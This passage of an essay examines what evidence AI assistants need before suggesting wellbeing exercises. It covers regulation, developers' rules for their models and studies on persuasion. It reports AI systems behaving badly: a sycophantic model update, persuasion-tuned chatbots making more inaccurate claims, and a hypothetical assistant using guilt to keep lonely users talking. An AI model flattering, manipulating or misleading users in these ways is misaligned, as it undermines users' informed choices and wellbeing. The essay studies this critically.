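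A company without that proof can apply for a provisional listing. Doctors can then prescribe the app while the company runs its study, normally for up to 12 months. An analysis of the first 69 apps, *Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications (DiGAs) Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare*, found that 57 began this way. By February 2025 the regulator had decided 38 of those cases. Of these apps, 74% earned a permanent listing and 26% were dropped from the directory.

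By the end of 2025, the scheme had listed 74 apps in total and removed 16 of them, according to the insurers' association GKV-Spitzenverband. The scheme therefore lets patients use some apps whose benefit is never proven, but it gives developers a deadline for proving it, which developers of general-purpose assistants do not have.

### Manipulation and companionship

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose assistants, but it regulates harm rather than benefit. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's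 age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An ordinary suggestion to write a gratitude list falls far below this threshold, even if it wastes ten minutes a night and the assistant exaggerates the research. The Act might be more relevant if an assistant used guilt to keep a lonely user talking and the user's health suffered as a result.

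American states have concentrated on therapy and companionship. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) reports that state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026. A 2025 Illinois law bars companies from offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional provides it, but exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A company can legally offer the gratitude list there as self-help, but could break the law by calling it therapy.

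Utah's 2025 law comes closer to requiring evidence. A company accused of practising therapy without a licence has a defence if, among other things, it tests its mental health chatbot before release and regularly afterwards. The tests must aim to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. A chatbot that doesn't help its users could still meet this safety standard.

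California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A general assistant that remembers its users may qualify, although the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide and remind users they know are minors to take breaks. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that individuals can sue under the law without waiting for a regulator, and lists New York and Connecticut among the other states with laws on companion chatbots. California does not require operators to show that their chatbots reduce loneliness or improve wellbeing.

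### One gratitude prompt under each set of rules

Suppose a product displays the message "Before bed, write down three things that went well today, and why." The table shows what evidence of benefit each set of rules would probably require if the message came from a wellness app, a product sold as a treatment for depression, or a general assistant replying to a user who complained about a bad week.

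| Rules | Wellness app | Treatment for depression | General assistant, unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | None | Usually a controlled trial, with a sham or active comparison | None, unless the developer intends the assistant as treatment |
| FTC advertising rules | Generally a randomised trial for any health benefit advertised | Generally a randomised trial | None for the suggestion itself, in most cases |
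| NICE framework, if offered to the health service | Light (probably Tier B) | Evidence of effectiveness (Tier C) | Not covered |
| German prescription scheme | Not eligible | Comparative study, possibly after a provisional listing | Not eligible |
| EU ban on manipulation | None | None | None |
| Illinois therapy law | None, as self-help | None, but a licensed professional must provide the therapy | None, as self-help |

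Small changes of wording can move a prompt into a different regulatory category. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a set of slides for the November meeting, gives three examples. An app with daily motivational tips to reduce stress and promote a positive outlook is not a device. An app that gives patients diagnosed with anxiety a "Skill of the Day" is intended for people with an illness, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules because the risk is low. An app that provides computerised behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder needs review.

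A company could present the same gratitude prompt as a daily tip, a coping skill for people with a diagnosis, or part of a course of therapy. Which rules apply depends on the purpose the company states. That makes sense if people who expect treatment might give up a better one. But a user with undiagnosed depression can also receive the "daily tip" and may put off seeing a doctor too.

### What developers tell their models

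Developers' own rules cover ordinary conversations, which the law mostly does not. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document used in training that describes the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. Under it, Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic. If someone decides to do something legal but dangerous to themselves, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs.

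The constitution also warns against sycophancy and against encouraging people to rely on Claude when that isn't in their interest. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, by adding something to people's lives rather than making them feel compelled to return. Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Claude can give emotional support to someone who seeks it, but should show that it cares about the person having other support too.

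Under its constitution, Claude may try to persuade people by sharing evidence, making arguments and appealing to emotions where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling a user how it was influencing them, the constitution treats that as a warning sign.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or emphasising facts selectively. The assistant should help people make their own decisions and should not flatter them. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting real-world ties, under which the assistant should not encourage isolation or emotional dependence on itself.

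Both companies also want their models to volunteer useful information. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should do so if it reasonably concludes that the user would want the information. This principle could justify suggesting a gratitude list to the user with the bad week, or staying silent because the user only wanted to grumble. Both decisions depend on what the user wants to hear, and the constitution doesn't specify how strong the evidence for the exercise must be.

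The closest thing to an evidence standard is the requirement to be honest. The constitution says Claude should express no more confidence than the evidence supports, and the Model Spec calls for making uncertainty clear when it matters. Claude could say that gratitude exercises tend to lift mood briefly, but should not promise a happier life. These rules apply more to claims about a nudge than to the nudge itself. An assistant that suggests writing a gratitude list without mentioning research makes no factual claim beyond implying that the list is worth trying.

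Neither document names an outcome that would show whether the model is good for people, such as life satisfaction a month later. Anthropic instead relies on humanity's accumulated wisdom about what it means to be a positive presence in someone's life, and on what users would endorse. A developer could test for user endorsement by asking users later whether they were glad of the advice, though people can be glad of advice that had no effect.

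### What developers measure

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it judges ChatGPT less by time spent or clicks than by whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but return visits are a poor measure of wellbeing.

Since the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, OpenAI has reported more tests of how its models handle vulnerable users. In October of that year, it said that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and that a new version of its model gave 65% to 80% fewer undesirable replies in conversations involving psychosis, self-harm or emotional dependence. It did not report whether the people who received the new model's replies fared better.

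Research on users themselves is rarer. The main example of a developer helping to study its own general assistant this way is OpenAI's four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab, which measured users' later loneliness and dependence. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude found that users' language tended to become slightly more positive by the end. Anthropic cautioned that this could not show a lasting emotional benefit, because it had analysed only what people wrote within single conversations.

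### Professional guidance

The American Psychological Association issued a non-binding health advisory on generative AI chatbots and wellness apps in November 2025. It warned that these products lack the evidence and regulation needed to ensure users' safety, and advised people not to rely on them in place of qualified care. It also called for randomised trials and studies that follow users over time.

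At the FDA meeting that month, the association's Vaile Wright said that companies market some products for one purpose and people use them for another. She asked for stronger evidence before and after such products go on sale. According to the FDA's minutes, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that no high-quality evidence showed generative AI could deliver mental health treatment, although Nicholas Jacobson had presented favourable results for Therabot earlier that day. They may have meant different things by "high-quality", since Therabot had outperformed only a waitlist group.

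Wright also proposed a public register of mental health tools that the FDA has cleared, so people could tell them apart from untested ones. A year later, the FDA had still not cleared any mental health chatbots.

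## How strong the evidence should be before an assistant nudges

Legally, developers are mostly free to decide how much evidence a general-purpose assistant needs before it suggests a gratitude list. Some experts want trials first, as for medicines. Others would base the standard on the benefits promised and who might be hurt, or would accept weak evidence for any suggestion that takes almost no time or effort. Critics of nudging argue that even a proven benefit doesn't justify steering people without their consent.

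### Trials first

People who get useless help often feel better anyway, as the depressed adults did after their lesson about trout. So neither users nor developers can tell from experience whether a suggestion works. Regulators deal with the same problem in medicine by making companies test drugs before selling them.

For *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026), Cooper, Guridi and colleagues interviewed 24 experts in health technology, policy, ethics and clinical care about tools such as ChatGPT. One psychiatry researcher said medicine's standards apply well to any tool that claims to relieve specific symptoms. Some experts would also reject a tool with modest claims if it did little to help users. A psychiatric nurse practitioner thought most mental health interventions have little potential for harm, so "limited utility would be the bigger concern".

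Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) supports part of this position. It notes that most measures of wellbeing rely on correlates, and that a programme designed around a correlation may fail in practice. Developers therefore need experiments to find out what causes wellbeing, and should keep monitoring users after launch. But the study doesn't call for a trial before every piece of advice. It holds that assistants should not harm wellbeing, and takes no position on whether they should try to improve it.

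A strict rule can put the companies that follow it at a disadvantage. Woebot, which once operated in over 120 countries, shut down while seeking FDA approval. Cooper and colleagues attribute this partly to the agency's uncertainty about how to regulate it and partly to competition from language models whose makers had not sought approval. If only products marketed as treatments need trials, users may move to untested ones.

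### Matching the bar to the promise and the risk

Most of the experts preferred to start from what a tool guarantees. The maker of an over-the-counter drug promises relief from a specific complaint, so it has to show that the drug works. The maker of a nutritional supplement promises healthy people some general improvement and guarantees very little. The study also compares a primary care provider, who has to deliver effective treatment or refer the patient elsewhere, with a yoga instructor, who guarantees no health benefit.

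On this view, an assistant that suggests a gratitude list to a healthy user resembles the supplement or the yoga instructor. The experts worried less about whether such tools work than about whether people use them instead of seeing a doctor or a friend. Developers should therefore measure this substitution too. The French trial of daily AI conversations found that users ate dinner alone more often, which would matter more than finding no effect on mood.

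Cooper and colleagues also propose a minimum standard that is less demanding than a full clinical trial. Every tool should have an "active ingredient", a mechanism that research has already shown to improve wellbeing, even if nobody has tested the tool itself. Gratitude exercises would meet this standard if the promised benefit is a temporary improvement in mood. The experts considered tools with no identifiable active ingredient risky, and the study's example is a person using ordinary ChatGPT to de-stress.

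The logic of a sliding bar fits in a short formula. Let p be the chance that a suggestion helps, b the gain if it does, h the loss if it harms instead, and c the cost in time and effort either way. The suggestion is worth making if

p × b > (1 − p) × h + c, or p > (h + c) / (b + h).

Suppose that a gratitude list would raise a healthy user's life satisfaction by 0.2 points if it works and lower it by 0.02 if it backfires, and that the effort of writing it is equivalent to losing another 0.02 points. The assistant needs to be only 18% confident that the list helps to justify suggesting it. For a user with undiagnosed depression who might put off seeing a doctor, the harm from backfiring could be 0.3 points, which raises the required confidence to 64%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same suggestion can require much stronger evidence for some people than for others.

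An assistant often can't tell these two users apart. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the same tool may be used for small talk one moment and to discuss self-harm the next, and they leave the problem to future research. Developers can also reduce the evidence they need by promising nothing. An assistant built for everyone and for no particular purpose would then need the least evidence, although it reaches the most people.

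The experts also disagreed over whether benefits to many can justify severe harm to a few. Most experts in medicine and health policy thought so. The nurse practitioner compared such a tool to lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that causes a potentially fatal skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. Experts in ethics and design were more reluctant, and one cited the lawsuit over a teenager who died by suicide after using Character.AI. Patients accept lamotrigine's risk because bipolar disorder is severe, but the brief improvement in mood from a gratitude list could justify only a tiny risk.

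### Cheap suggestions and untested alternatives

One designer of health technology told Cooper and colleagues that there is nothing wrong with an ineffective tool unless someone can prove it harms an individual. A user can ignore a gratitude list or give it up after two nights. If the developer waits three years for a good trial and the list turns out to help, users will have gone without it in the meantime.

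The alternatives to the list are untested too. Nobody has run a large trial of sympathising with someone about their manager, or of saying nothing about exercises. Most advice from friends hasn't been tested in a trial either.

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who popularised nudging, make a similar argument against people who object to all steering. They imagine a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director has to put something there, and she could choose the order that makes customers best off, a random order, the order that makes them as fat as possible, or the order that gives them what they would have chosen anyway. Sunstein and Thaler favour the first, since customers often have no settled preference for her to follow.

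When a user mentions a bad week, an assistant has to reply somehow, and any reply may affect what the user does next. Some influence is therefore unavoidable, but the assistant can sympathise or ask a question without recommending an exercise, let alone sending a reminder every evening.

Sunstein and Thaler want planners to make a serious attempt to measure the costs and benefits of each outcome. If the cafeteria director doesn't know which order of food is best for her customers, random ordering makes more sense than they allow, because she could vary the order at random from day to day, record what people eat, and find out. A developer that doesn't know whether suggesting a list is better than sympathising can test the two in the same way.

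An assistant can reasonably rely on weak evidence when its suggestion really does take little effort and is easy to reverse. Ten minutes of writing in a notebook usually meets both conditions. A month of confiding in a chatbot instead of a sister is harder to undo, even though each conversation is free and the user can stop at any time.

### Consent as a separate requirement

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish freedom, which concerns the options people have, from autonomy, which is control over their own evaluations and deliberation. In an essay quoted at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins 2018), they ask readers to imagine that the government flashes the subliminal message "Brush your teeth!" during television programmes, and that it works. A law that punishes drivers for not wearing seat belts restricts freedom more than this message does, but a driver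 who grudgingly buckles up has still made a choice, while the viewer has lost some control over how they choose. More evidence that brushing prevents tooth decay would not answer the objection that the message reduces viewers' autonomy.

Hausman and Welch accept persuasion by facts and valid arguments, and nudges such as cooling-off periods, which give people time to think without pushing them toward either option. They also consider it permissible to shape choices when doing so is unavoidable. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2015) replies to critics of nudging that people keep their full agency because they can still choose otherwise, and that they always choose within some arrangement of options. Hausman and Welch had already granted much of the second point, but argued that deliberate shaping differs from accidental shaping because it imposes one person's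 will on another.

It also matters who decides what counts as better off. Thaler and Sunstein's standard is people's own preferences, corrected for mistakes. Hausman objects in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that, by behavioural economists' own findings, people have no stable ranking of their options to correct. A trial can't settle what counts as better off. If a daily exercise makes people calmer but less ambitious, a trial can measure both changes, but only the user can say whether the trade-off is worth it.

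*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that developers should aim for human flourishing as well as safety. It contrasts "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own deeper goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. The team thinks users who want an assistant that just follows instructions should be able to have one.

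*Positive Alignment* takes positive psychology as its model and cites research in which positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms. But White and colleagues' corrected estimates for depression were mostly close to zero, which weakens that part of the case. A user who agrees to guidance because an assistant has overstated such findings hasn't given informed consent, so assistants need evidence even when users agree to be guided.

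*Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a paper on chatbots that support patients, gives examples of how a chatbot might respect a user's goals. "You set a goal of walking daily, want to go now?" is a nudge, because the goal is the user's own. Telling that user to walk 10,000 steps a day replaces the goal with somebody else's. The paper also classes invented statistics about other patients and appeals to guilt about family as manipulation. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, says users should be able to see that a nudge comes from the system, weaken it or turn it off, and give explicit consent when the stakes are high.

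Consent can also become outdated. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which agreeing to an AI system now allows it to narrow a person's choices later in ways they couldn't have foreseen. For example, someone who accepts "helpful suggestions" in January may not expect the assistant to bring up their marriage in June. Asking for consent again when the subject changes would help, but it would also mean more interruptions.

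### When the assistant can win the argument

The case for accepting weak evidence assumes that users can easily say no, and persuasion makes that harder. The best evidence on how persuasive language models are comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

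On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to the control group. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. In the experiment with a follow-up, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later, so the effect wasn't just politeness toward the chatbot.

Hackenburg and colleagues then examined what made some models and instructions more persuasive. Using personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling, appeals to the participant's moral values and other techniques from psychology were less effective. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

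The extra claims were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive condition |
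|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

One of the training methods shows how accuracy can fall without anyone intending it. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. The procedure did not check whether the reply was true. Among the open models the researchers had trained for general conversation, the method raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

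It seems more likely that people respond to the quantity of evidence than to the falsehoods themselves, and that a model producing a lot of evidence gets more of it wrong. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, but it suggests that a developer could insist on accuracy without making its assistant much less convincing.

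These effects may not carry over to habits, because agreeing with a political statement is easier than writing a list every night. AI has also become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

A more persuasive assistant should need stronger evidence before it nudges, even if everything it says is true. A user who says that gratitude lists sound silly may know something the assistant doesn't, such as that they tried one last year and it made them feel guilty. If users can easily refuse, many of the people whom the exercise doesn't suit will decline it. An assistant that persuades them to try it anyway may lower the average benefit among those who take it up. It could also accurately quote Sin and Lyubomirsky's average of 0.61 and leave out the corrected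 estimate of about 0.20.

### What 100 million users change

People who want a high standard of evidence often point to scale. Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, and a new feature raises their life satisfaction by d = 0.05. On a 0-to-10 scale with a standard deviation of 2, that is 0.1 points each, which no individual would notice. The total across all users is 10 million points, as much as raising 5 million people's life satisfaction by 2 points each.

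Suppose the only trial of the feature had about 3,100 people per group and found no difference, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05. That interval is compatible with anything from a loss of 10 million points to a gain of 10 million, even though most psychologists would call this a large trial with a clear null result.

A one-off suggestion would have a much smaller effect than that, because most people wouldn't act on it. If it leads an extra 1.4% of users to write gratitude lists, as a typical government nudge might, and the lists raise their life satisfaction by d = 0.20, the total gain is 560,000 points. If each of those 1.4 million people writes for ten minutes a night for a week, they spend about 1.6 million hours in total. Whether that is a good use of their time depends heavily on whether the 0.20 estimate is right and how long the gain lasts.

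Having many users is not by itself a reason for the assistant to stay silent. Multiplying the benefits, harms and costs in the formula for p by 100 million leaves the required confidence unchanged. If a suggestion is worth the risk for one person, it is worth the risk for everyone like them, and withholding it from 100 million people is a correspondingly large mistake.

Scale does change the value of testing a feature. Suppose a feature is equally likely to raise or lower life satisfaction by 0.1 points. Launching it untested gains nothing on average. A trial that reliably showed which it does would let the developer launch it only if it helped, for an average gain of 0.05 points per user. Across 1,000 users that adds up to 50 points, which hardly justifies a trial, but across 100 million it adds up to 5 million points, and the trial costs about the same.

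Scale also weakens the comparison with friends. Suppose a million friends each advise 100 people, and each friend's advice is equally likely to help or harm those people by about 0.1 points each, independently of what the other friends advise. The gains and losses mostly cancel out, leaving a total gain or loss of around 10,000 points. If one assistant gives all 100 million people the same advice, the total gain or loss is 10 million points. The friends' advice is no better tested, but a mistake by one friend affects only 100 people.

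### What a decisive trial needs

For two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, using the usual two-sided 5% test, takes about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

people in each group.

| True effect (d) | Points on the 0–10 scale | People per group | Margin of error if the trial finds no difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 390 | ±0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 1,570 | ±0.07 |
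| 0.05 | 0.1 | 6,280 | ±0.035 |

If only half the group does an exercise with an effect of 0.20, the trial needs 1,570 people per group instead of 390. If 30% also drop out before the last questionnaire, the researchers should recruit about 2,250 per group. A null result from a trial that size would still be consistent with a loss of up to 0.07, or a total of 14 million points across 100 million users. A developer worried about small harms would need a larger trial.

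For an assistant with 100 million users, two groups of 1,570 are about one user in 32,000. Consent, independence and publication are harder requirements to meet than sample size.

Companies routinely run A/B tests without asking each user. That may be acceptable for the colour of a button, but not for a month-long test of whether a feature makes people lonelier. A developer could invite users to join a standing research panel, tell them that it will compare several kinds of suggestion, and explain the details afterwards. Panel members would know they were in an experiment, but would be less likely to change their behaviour to fit what they think it is testing. People who join may be more interested in self-improvement than those who don't, so even if a feature helps the panel, the developer still needs to launch it gradually and monitor its effects.

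Outside researchers should choose, or at least approve, the comparison group and the outcomes, and they should have access to the data. The choice of outcomes matters because, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains, random assignment can show that a system changed what the researchers measured, but not that this measure captures the benefit the developer claims.

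A developer should also register every trial and publish every result, including the failures, as the two nudge units did for the researchers who studied them. AI researchers aren't yet expected to do this. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) notes that machine learning conferences don't require preregistration, and that a leading conference's author checklist doesn't mention it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines, adapted from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering, meant to help establish common standards.

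Even a good trial can go out of date when a model is updated. Hackenburg and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. A trial of the first version would have been a poor guide to the second. Developers can't repeat a month-long trial for every update. They could test an exercise once in a large trial, use quick tests to check how each new model delivers it, and repeat the full trial when those tests show a substantial change.

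### From answering a question to steering by default

The four positions differ least on answering a request and most on steering by default. The table applies each to the gratitude list.

| What the assistant does | Trials first | Bar matched to promise and risk | Weak evidence if cheap | Consent required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a request for ideas | Suggest only exercises that trials support | Modest evidence, more if the user seems unwell | Acceptable | Given by asking |
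| Volunteers the list | Test volunteering as well as the exercise | Modest evidence, plus attention to signs of illness | Acceptable | Ask before suggesting |
| Persuades a reluctant user | Test the effect on people who first refused | Stronger evidence, since the assistant promises more | Doubtful, because refusing is harder | Accurate reasons only, and accept a refusal |
| Sends reminders by default | Test the whole feature first | Test the whole feature for displacement and harm | Acceptable if easy to switch off | Users opt in |

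The evidence for gratitude lists is strong enough for an assistant to suggest them when a user asks for ideas, because the user will hear several and can compare them with what they know about themselves. The assistant should say only that the exercise may lift their mood for a while. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* suggests more restraint over choices that change who a person is, such as whether to become a parent. It cites an argument that people have a right to discover for themselves who they will become by making such a choice, and that even well-reasoned persuasion can intrude on that right.

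If the user has only complained, the exercise is no riskier, but the suggestion may be unwelcome. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) describes research, much of it in workplaces, in which people found unrequested help from AI intrusive. It proposes that such help can threaten people's self-image and so make them less likely to use it. A person who has just described a dreadful week might well hear "try gratitude" as criticism. The assistant can first ask, in one sentence, whether they want ideas or just want to talk. If they want ideas, the suggestion is then help they asked for.

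The evidence for gratitude lists is currently too weak to justify persuasion. Their average effect on life satisfaction is around d = 0.12 within minutes and unknown a month later, so an assistant has little reason to press the case once a user has declined. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) argues that justified paternalism by AI is probably rare, and that the clearest cases are when the system helps people choose in line with their own goals and values. An assistant could reasonably remind a user who wants to quit smoking why they decided to, because the goal is theirs and the evidence that quitting helps is overwhelming.

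The argument for requiring trials first is most convincing for default steering. The developer has months to plan it, the same feature reaches everyone, and most users won't have asked for it. Given the results of the French trial, nobody can assume that a friendly evening check-in is harmless. Before turning one on for everyone, a developer could recruit volunteers, give the check-in to a random half of them, and compare the two halves' loneliness, life satisfaction and time with friends after a month or two.
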